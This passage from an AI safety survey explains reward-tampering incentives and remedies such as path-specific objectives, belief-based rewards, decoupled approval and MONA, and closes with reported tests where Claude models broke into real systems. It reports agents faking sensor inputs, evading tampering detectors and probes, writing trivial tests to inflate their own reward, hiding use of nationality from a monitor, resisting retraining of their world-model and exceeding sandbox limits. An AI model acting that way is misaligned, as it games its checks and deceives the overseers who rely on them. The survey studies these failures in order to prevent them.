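A counterfactual reward function scores the agent on its effects on the world but not on its effects on the reward function. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this idea to any variable the designers want to protect. The paper calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a programmer to rank them.

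Let $Z$ be the delicate variable, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent maximises the expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

the utility that would result if it took $a$ while $Z$ behaved as it would have under $\bar a$. This is the kind of nested counterfactual that defines a control incentive, used here as an objective. It counts only effects that reach the utility without passing through $Z$. The arrows from the agent's actions to $Z$ are missing from the diagram for this objective, so the agent has no control incentive on $Z$.

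Designers can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted default policy, by using a rule for how $Z$ normally evolves, or by holding $Z$ at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. When the protected variable $Z$ is the reward function, simulating a trusted default policy gives a counterfactual reward function, and holding $Z$ at its present value gives current-reward-function optimisation.

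Farquhar and colleagues test the method on an agent fetching ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and earns 10. With the person's position protected, the agent scores every plan as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. If a random slip pushes the person in anyway, the agent takes the short path and has no reason to help the person out of the river.

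The guarantee covers only what the agent could gain through $Z$. The agent may still change $Z$ as a side effect, so the method is safe only if $Z$ is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Their second experiment simulates an unstable case, a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Protecting the users' preferences slowed but did not stop their drift, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted the preferences somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster because they repeat the same topics.

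The default can itself favour influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines a closely related objective, which scores outcomes by the preferences a person would have had without the AI system. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would hate being one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so an assistant pursuing this objective would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be miserable. The assistant also gets no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

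Removing a causal path from an agent's objective also removes the agent's incentive to use that path for good. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained agents on two small games. In the first, a weak player can pretend to be strong to avoid an attack. Removing the player's incentive to influence its opponent's decision made it honest. In the second, a player can earn points only by advising someone else how to bet. Removing the incentive to influence that person's decision left the player unable to learn, because every policy scored the same. A method that checked whole policies and rejected deceptive ones found the best honest policy in both games, but it needed a safe policy to start from and had to examine every possible situation.

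Outside a simulator, the objective is also hard to compute. Farquhar and colleagues show that beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine effects along chosen paths, so designers need further assumptions about how the world works. They also have to draw the causal graph and at least partly observe $Z$, which is difficult when $Z$ is someone's beliefs. Finally, designers have to decide which variables deserve protection, an ethical choice that they cannot make using the graph.

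## Rewarding histories or beliefs instead of the latest observation

If an agent tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera lens, an intact reward function may still reward it for the picture. Protecting or learning the reward function doesn't help, so the designer has to change the function's input.

An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason to leave the lens clear, because it may need to see to earn later reward. That reason can be weak, as in the grid with fake images, where an agent with a covered view loses almost nothing because it can find the goal area by counting its steps. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent no longer has this reason, because it can cover that camera and still see through its own.

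### Reward computed from the whole history

One remedy is to let the reward depend on everything the agent has done and observed:

$$R_t=R(O_1,A_1,\dots,O_t,A_t;\Theta^R_t)$$

Everitt and Hutter argue that some function of this form removes the gain from reward-input tampering, provided that some deterministic policy reliably does the task. A deterministic policy prescribes exactly one action after each history, so the reward function can compare each action the agent has taken with the prescribed one. It gives a reward of 1 as long as every action matches and 0 from the first mismatch onwards. In the grid, it would reward an agent that goes one step up, one step right and then stops. An agent that sets off to collect fake diamonds gets 0 from its first wrong step onwards, however many diamonds it sees.

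This has little practical use, because a designer who can write down such a function already has the policy and could run it. Designers want a function that detects when the task is finished and leaves the agent to find a good way of finishing it. That is hard when the agent can influence the function's inputs. Even the existence claim can fail in a random or unfamiliar environment, where no policy can do the task reliably unless observations carry some information about it. A history-based function also gives no protection once the agent has replaced it, because the original no longer determines the reward.

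A more useful function would infer from the record where the diamond really is. In the grid, the agent's moves show how often it has visited the tile that adds fake diamonds, so the function could discount the fake ones. In a larger world, the function would need a model of how actions and events produce observations, which an agent that plans ahead already has.

### Reward computed from a world-model

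*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes computing reward from the agent's own world-model. For example, Hibbard can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees, but he doesn't revise his beliefs about the real world because he knows the film is make-believe.

The agent first finds the most probable model $q$ of its environment, given its history $h$. The model has internal states $z$, which can represent things the agent never observes directly. The utility of the history is then an average over these states:

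$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent learns its model. The function therefore contains a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to some structure in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden variable is either true or false. Every fourth step it takes a new value at random, and otherwise it stays the same. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. It can observe the variable, but it can also replace its observation with any value. If it leaves its observations unaltered, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, for an average score of $0.75+0.25\times0.5=0.875$. The table compares Hibbard's agent with one that scores its predictions against its observations.

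| What the agent's guess has to match | Average score if it watches | Average score if it replaces its observations |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The hidden variable, as its model estimates it | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard's agent can't fool itself, because its model includes the effects of its own actions. If the agent replaces an observation, the model treats the substitute as no evidence about the variable. This is why Hibbard insists that the utility function depend on actions as well as observations.

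The agent keeps observing the variable only because it changes at random. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything and would have no further reason to observe. He supports his proposal with two examples rather than a general proof.

The content of the utility function also matters. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some utility functions directly assign high utility to self-delusion. A world-model can include the agent's own sensors and reward signal. If utility is computed from the modeled signal, the agent can fix the signal at its maximum and correctly believe that it is high. To avoid this, a utility function for collecting diamonds has to depend on where the diamonds are rather than on what the camera shows.

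Rewarding beliefs is a special case of rewarding histories. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard notes that the agent infers its model from its entire history, so a utility function defined on the model is also a function of that history. Everitt and Hutter add that beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarise. Using beliefs saves the designer from writing a summary of the history.

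### When the world-model changes

Everitt and Hutter call this summary a belief state, $B_t$. It might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function takes it as input, so $R_t=R(B_t;\Theta^R)$. But the numbers in a belief state have meaning only within a particular world-model. Two models might both assign 90% probability to the diamond being in the goal area, but one encodes this as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the other as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If the reward function returns the first number, the same belief gets a reward of 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under the other.

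| What the agent is 90% sure of | Reward with the first model | Reward with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the goal area | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The diamond is outside it | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An agent that switches from the first model to the second will start pushing the diamond out of the goal area, even though neither the world nor the reward function has changed. Ordinary retraining or tampering could cause such a switch.

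*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the general problem that an agent whose utility function refers to objects in its old model has to translate the function before it can use a new model. Defining utility on raw observations avoids the translation, since the set of possible observations stays the same, but it brings back the incentive to fake observations.

Write $\Theta^{PM}_t$ for the world-model in use at step $t$. For a TI-considering agent, which takes into account that its later actions may serve a different aim, the diagram contains the path

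$$A_1\to\Theta^{PM}_2\to A_2\to B^1_3\to R^1_3$$

where $B^1_3$ is the belief state that today's model would form at step 3. The agent may therefore gain by preserving its world-model, for instance by preventing its designers from retraining it. It could also let the model change and rewrite the reward function to match. The prospect of better predictions need not win it over, because, as Hibbard points out, an agent can't look ahead with its present model to establish that another model would be more accurate.

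A TI-ignoring agent plans as if today's model will guide all its later actions. It has no control incentive on future models if the reward function is fixed, the world-model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent plans as if it will not treat later models as evidence about the world. Designers can then retrain the model without the agent resisting. But if retraining swaps the two numbers, the agent will pursue the reversed aim just as readily, so the designers have to update the reward function along with the model.

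### What the beliefs have to contain

The reward function has to interpret belief states correctly, or the agent could get reward by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets. Everitt and Hutter argue that a stable world-model makes correct interpretation possible in principle, because the same belief then always has the same encoding.

The beliefs also have to include progress on the task. A model trained to predict observations need not track anything that observations will never reveal. Suppose a cleaning robot has to remove dust from under a sofa, where its camera never points. Its model can predict every future image without representing that dust, so its belief state may not include whether the job is done. The designer can help by rewarding the robot only when its beliefs make it clear that the task is complete. The robot then has an incentive to look under the sofa,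 if it can.

The grid with fake images meets both requirements if the reward function can read the diamond's position from the agent's beliefs. The agent starts with a clear view, so it can learn where the diamond is. If it later covers its view with four fakes, it can clear them by adding a fifth, and what it sees next depends on where the real diamond is. A model trained to predict observations therefore predicts them better if it remembers the diamond's position. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has carried out each plan.

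| Plan | Reward from the latest observation | Reward for following the exact policy | Reward from beliefs about the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond into the goal area | at most 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add four fakes and go to the goal area | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Add four fakes, then push the diamond | 4 | 0 | 1, after a delay |

When the reward is computed from the agent's beliefs, the fakes only waste time. This result would be less certain if the fakes were permanent, because nothing the agent saw after covering all four tiles would depend on the real diamond. Its model could then stop tracking the diamond's position without its predictions getting worse.

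### Reading beliefs from trained networks

Researchers have begun to compute rewards from the internal states of language models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that detect a concept in a network's internal activity) to recognise whether the model Gemma-3-12B-IT had properly corrected or withdrawn a false claim. The training labels came from a larger model that could search the web. The researchers then rewarded Gemma according to the probes' scores.

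The resulting system made 58% fewer false claims when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors initially. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of its text more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written grades at picking good corrections, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates. The network's internal state therefore held information that was missing from its written grades.

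During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. Because the copy's encoding stays fixed, training can't raise the reward by changing how the model represents its beliefs. However, the reward then depends on the frozen copy's beliefs, not the agent's. Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the trained model had learned to evade the probes, but they think it might with more training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model easily evaded simple probes during training as its responses grew longer, but a probe that weighted different parts of the response was more robust.

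Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, instead used the beliefs of the model in training. Their model plays Twenty Questions, and after each question it earns a reward for any rise in the probability $b_t$ that it gives to the true answer:

$$\lambda\max(\log b_t-\log b_{t-1},\,0)$$

With this reward added to the usual one for winning, a model with 4 billion parameters won 33.7% of its games, compared with 24.4% for a standard method. Training worked best with $\lambda=0.1$ and collapsed at 0.5 and above. The method needs a known answer during training, which gives the reward function a fixed answer against which to measure the model's beliefs. The formula also leaves a loophole because it ignores falls in $b_t$. A model whose confidence fell and then recovered would earn reward for the same progress twice.

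When a model is rewarded for confidence without a known answer to check against, training can raise the reward by changing the model's beliefs without improving its answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained models on their own certainty. Directly maximising certainty led to collapse, while a method that used it only to weight the model's answers against each other remained stable. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), two small models trained with certainty as the sole reward became more certain while their accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) also used certainty as the sole reward, and found that penalising movement away from the original model slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

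Observations can help keep beliefs accurate. In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote down its beliefs about a simulated household before each action. It earned reward for the share of these beliefs that the next observation supported, not counting those that the observation couldn't check. The full method completed 93.2% of tasks, against 72.8% for a standard method. Most of this gain came from parts of the method other than the belief reward, which raised success from 93.0% to 96.9% in a separate comparison. The beliefs are written statements, so they may not match the network's internal state. An agent that can tamper with its sensors could also fake the observations used to check them.

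### A design for both kinds of tampering

Everitt and Hutter combine reward from beliefs with a TI-ignoring current-reward-function agent. At step $k$, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(B^k_t;\Theta^R_k)$$

It uses today's world-model to forecast the beliefs that each policy would lead to, and today's reward function to score them.

No path leads from an action through a later reward function or a later world-model to a reward that the agent counts, so it has no control incentive on either. The sensors are different. Write $\Theta^O_2$ for the relation between the world and what the sensors show at step 2. The diagram still contains the path

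$$A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to B^1_2\to R^1_2$$

The path criterion therefore can't rule out an incentive to influence the sensors. The design relies on the reward function to make accurate sensors more valuable to the agent than false ones. It needs all of the following assumptions:

- The reward function, the world-model and the belief states are private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's actions.
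- The reward for a future step depends on the beliefs at that step, and not on the reward function then in force.
- The agent plans as if today's reward function and world-model will guide all its later actions, and as if it will learn nothing from later versions of either.
- The reward function interprets belief states correctly, including after the world-model changes.
- Observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done, and the agent is able to obtain them.
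- The intended task stays the same, and the reward function either describes it correctly or receives the corrections it needs.
- Time passes in discrete steps, and the agent has well-defined channels for acting and observing.
- The agent learns while acting in the world where it earns its rewards, and it has no aims other than reward.

The privacy assumption limits how people can use what they learn from an agent's beliefs. A probe that only computes reward satisfies this assumption. If the probe also sets off an alarm that brings an engineer, the agent's beliefs affect the world directly. Even a TI-ignoring agent could then gain by changing its world-model, if the change would keep the engineer away or bring one in to help.

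## Training methods derived from the analysis and their results

Many reinforcement learners can't judge imagined futures by their current reward function. They only try actions, receive a reward after each one, and become more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. For these learners, designers have to remove incentives by changing what feedback training uses and which actions get credit for it.

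### Feedback stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent can tamper with all the feedback it learns from. In an ordinary simulator, reward reaches the learning program through a channel that the agent's actions can't affect. REALab has no such channel and instead stores each number as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too.

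The simulator measures tampering as the difference between the number written to the blocks and the number the agent reads. Kumar and colleagues warn that this difference doesn't prove the agent has an incentive to tamper, since it may knock a block by accident. They advise comparing each agent with a baseline and checking how well it does the task.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

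### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this world to test a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor gives each possible action $a$ in state $s$ an approval rating $\delta(s,a)$ that accounts for its long-term consequences. The learner can therefore be myopic and favour the action with the highest current rating. This removes the incentive to prepare for later tampering, but an action that immediately moves the blocks can still raise its own rating.

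Decoupling is meant to remove that gain. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and requests a rating of the other, $k$, from the supervisor. The rating it receives then changes how likely the policy is to choose $k$. If $a$ corrupts the rating, $a$ gets no credit for the higher number.

Suppose collecting an apple deserves a rating of 1 and moving the blocks deserves 0, but moving the blocks adds 10 to the next rating the agent reads. The policy chooses each action half the time.

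| | Average rating read for collecting | Average rating read for moving the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Feedback on an independently drawn action | 6 | 5 |

With decoupling, tampering raises both averages by 5 and leaves the true difference of 1 intact. The general proof, for policies trained by gradient steps, is nearly as short. Let $c_{s'}$ be the amount that the resulting state $s'$ adds to every rating. The average update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

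$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, which the program drew independently of $k$. The product's second factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to 1, so no change to $\theta$ can raise them all. The average update is therefore the same as if nobody had tampered.

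The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. If moving the blocks added 10 only to ratings of moving the blocks, the averages in the second row would be 1 and 5, and training would favour tampering. An agent that persuaded its supervisor to like one particular action would be tampering in this way.

The table below gives the results for the apple task. An agent with secure access to the true reward served as the baseline.

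| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary learner went for the blocks and neglected the apples. Agents that learned from approval of the action taken gathered apples until they came near a block, then picked up the block. With decoupled approval and policy gradients, tampering fell to the baseline rate seen when the agent gains nothing from it. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true reward, so it was a very good guide to the task, but the network was not designed to penalize tampering.

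Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising an ordinary learner whenever a trained detector flagged tampering. The detector detected all the tampering by an agent it had not seen before, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without being flagged.

### One step at a time, with an overseer's foresight

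*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) took a related approach with language models. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work together. For example, an agent might first disable a sensor and then exploit the lack of monitoring. The method does not require the overseer to recognise such a plan.

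At step $i$, an ordinary reinforcement learner chooses its action to maximise all the reward still to come, possibly discounted by $\gamma$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

A MONA agent maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The boxed agent BoMAI counts reward to the end of an episode, whereas MONA stops at the end of a step and relies on the overseer for foresight. In practice, the training program collects whole episodes as usual and then cuts them into single steps, so that a later reward never strengthens an earlier action.

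Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about control incentives. In their diagram, action $a_i$ affects state $s_i$, which determines the rewards for that step and influences the next state. When choosing $a_i$, an ordinary learner has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. A MONA agent has one only on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. The proof applies the path criterion to each agent:

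- For the ordinary learner, all rewards from step $i$ onwards are utility nodes. The path $a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\dots\to s_j\to r_j$ exists for every $j\ge i$, so every later state and reward lies on a path from the decision to utility.
- For the MONA agent, the only utility nodes are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. The action affects both of them through $s_i$, so the diagram admits control incentives on all three nodes. From $s_{i+1}$, arrows lead only to later states, actions and rewards, none of which is a utility node for this decision. No path to utility passes through them.

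The analysis treats later actions as chance nodes with fixed policies. The theorem's positive result shows only that the diagram allows an incentive. Safety depends on the negative result, which is that if the diagram rules out an incentive, there is none for any parameter values in the model.

It also depends on there being no arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r^A_i$. The overseer may predict an action's consequences but must rate the action before observing them.

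### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another language model graded for validity and correctness. It then wrote a program and received a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed. The setting represents work that people can't fully check, so they rely on the AI system to help define success. The two training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests.

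The ordinary learner came to write correct but trivial tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It received a higher observed reward than the MONA agent but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. This pattern held across ten training runs with each method.

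Suppose thorough tests get a grade of 0.9 and the program passes 70% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the program passes them all. The experiment weighted the grade for the tests a tenth as heavily as the reward for the program. An ordinary learner would therefore earn $0.09+0.7=0.79$ with thorough tests and $0.08+1=1.08$ with trivial ones. A MONA agent choosing its tests would compare only 0.09 with 0.08, so it would write the thorough ones.

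In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Daniel Filan pointed out to Lindner, one of the method's developers, that MONA would have no reason to prefer comprehensive tests to trivial ones if the grader gave both the same grade. Lindner answered that the grader was told to judge correctness but probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, which was likely the main reason the MONA agent did not write trivial ones. He considered such a grader a fair model of a person who finds ten identical tests odd but can't say exactly what is wrong with them. The team had not tried a grader that judged correctness alone.

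### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model had to judge invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

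The MONA agent scored about as high as an honest agent could. The ordinary learner scored well above that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's summaries. To test whether nationality was influencing the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary learner's reward fell sharply while the MONA agent's hardly moved, so the ordinary learner had found a way to use nationality that the monitor did not detect. The researchers could recognise its higher observed score as a sign of this undesired behaviour only because they knew the highest score an honest agent could get.

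In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but the results were much the same. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. If so, an agent can come to hide the basis of its decisions even when nobody trains it against a monitor.

### A camera that can be blocked

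The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. Excluding step penalties, this reward-input tampering raises the observed reward from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0, because the true reward subtracts 1 for the second box.

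The overseer's approval came from a policy that pushes in one box and stops. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead never learned to block the camera. Agents with longer horizons blocked it more often.

Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the approval. With more noise, the one-step agent did the task less reliably, and agents had to look further ahead to do it well. Even with a lot of noise, there was at least one horizon at which agents performed well without any reward hacking. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

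The researchers also trained neural networks in this grid and released the data. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used that data to calculate the final rates. The ordinary learner hacked its reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked its reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. The calculation confirms what the original data contain, but it is not a full repetition of the experiment.

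To test whether MONA had succeeded only because the agent never discovered how to block the camera, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked it. MONA training removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, so the change of incentive worked even when the agent already knew how to tamper.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

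An overseer who checks what an action leads to before approving it can give the agent an incentive to influence that check. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of a model, let it make the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent's own later decision did not affect this approval, so the agent could not gain by coordinating with its future self. But it could still gain by influencing the fixed model, and nationality again affected the decisions.

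The diagram shows why. Approval now depends on what happens after the action, which restores the missing arrow and completes the path

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to r^A_i$$

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. One of the safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this is very restrictive because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues would usually prefer the overseer to judge how useful the action is likely to be if the agent carries on. A prediction market would allow more surprising plans, but its traders might foresee a high reward without mentioning that it would come from a hack. The method that depends most on outcomes is for the overseer to play out the whole episode in the real world and use the final reward, which is ordinary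 reinforcement learning.

Approval that predicts future reward more accurately is not always safer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the reward an optimal policy would later collect. They offer this as evidence that short-sighted training need not limit ability. But if that reward is flawed, the optimal policy includes the hack, and approval that predicted the reward perfectly would teach the hack. Accurate approval worked in the grid because it predicted the reward the designers intended.

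The same problem can arise when an overseer approves a step by imagining its outcome. In the interview, Filan described an objection that Richard Ngo had made in 2020. An AI system writes the first paragraph of a book that would end up as propaganda for AI. The overseer foresees only that they will like the finished book, so they approve the paragraph. Lindner agreed that the best policy under such approval could include multi-step hacking, but thought training much less likely to discover it. He and Filan concluded that the danger arises when an overseer can foresee the good result but not the bad means, since an overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve the first step and one who foresees both will reject it.

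Having humans approve every action would be expensive, so a practical system would probably learn to predict their approval. Heath tried this in the camera grid, using simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. In the best run, the agent showed no reward hacking, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack its reward. The result shows that poor approval can leave an agent incompetent, but the lack of hacking doesn't establish that learned approval is safe.

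### Limits of the method

MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A penalty on long programs helped to prevent this. A chatbot can also flatter its user for a good rating in a single step. The theorem leaves a control incentive on approval, so the agent still gains by making an action look better than it is.

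The designers therefore have to decide how much the agent may do in one step. A longer step gives the agent more room both to find good strategies and to deceive the overseer. In the interview, Lindner advised allowing the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo.

The method may also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in training. A policy trained with MONA can still outperform the people who guide it. If approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn from each position, the policy earns at least as much as the expert, because at every step it picks the best action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. How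 much better it could become is an open question. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that player.

There is no general theorem that a shorter horizon reduces hacking. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to win approval, and then reach a state where the remaining steps are immediately rewarding. A longer horizon can also lower reward. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

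The experiments are also far from practical use. Lindner said that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them, and that nobody would build a coding agent the way their experiment did. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion that MONA would prevent, but the agents tried several ways of colluding without settling on any, so the experiment was inconclusive. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge.

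### Training that rewards later effects anyway

MONA's theorem describes the objective for a single action, but developers often run other selection processes around the learner. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that these processes can reward long-term effects even when each learner is myopic.

The main example is population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The researchers tested it on a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

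| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. A myopic agent should therefore always defect, even though constant cooperation yields 0 per step and constant defection yields −0.5. Cooperation in this game is a warning sign because it means the agent is sacrificing present reward to improve its later situation.

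Simple myopic learners almost always defected, but they often cooperated under population-based training with a large population. A learner that has been cooperating starts each step in a better position, so it tends to score higher when the training program compares learners. The program then copies that learner, even though the learner's own update rule ignores future rewards.

Even without this outer selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 failed to act myopically in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The table suggests that the agent cycles between the two moves. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 0.5, so it comes to prefer defection. Once it switches, each defection follows another and earns −0.5, so its estimate of defection's value falls and it goes back to cooperating. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore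 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, because the algorithm credits the current move with reward that came from the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where the articles shown change both what users like and which users stay. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Among recommenders above 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused larger changes than equally accurate ones trained normally. MONA would be vulnerable to the same problem if developers trained many agents with it and kept those with the highest reward over whole episodes. An agent that had found a multi-step hack by chance would then have an advantage, even though no training step had rewarded it for setting up the hack.

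As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited whichever learner came next. This sharply reduced cooperation in the game with both population-based training and Q-learning, but it did not work in the simulated news service.

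## Whether real systems match their diagrams

Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners cooperated because a program in the training setup copied high scorers, and their diagram left that program out. Any incentive analysis can go wrong if the real system contains a path that the diagram lacks, or if the trained model doesn't pursue the quantity that the diagram marks as utility. The theorems about control incentives assume that the diagram is right on both points, so the evidence for each has to come from elsewhere.

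### What a missing arrow claims

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues give two conditions for an accurate diagram. It should have a directed path from $X$ to $Y$ if and only if an outside change to $X$ could affect $Y$, and it has to allow for every statistical dependence that exists between the variables in reality. The analyst can still choose the level of detail.

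One observed effect can confirm an arrow in the diagram, but a missing arrow is harder to confirm because it means that no action the system could take would have the effect. Engineers can't try every action, so they infer the separation from how they built the system. The separation also has to hold in every copy. If a developer runs 1,000 test environments, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being open to the internet by mistake, the chance that all of them are closed is about 37%.

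Several separations of this kind failed in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the tests, which an outside partner had built, left the internet open.

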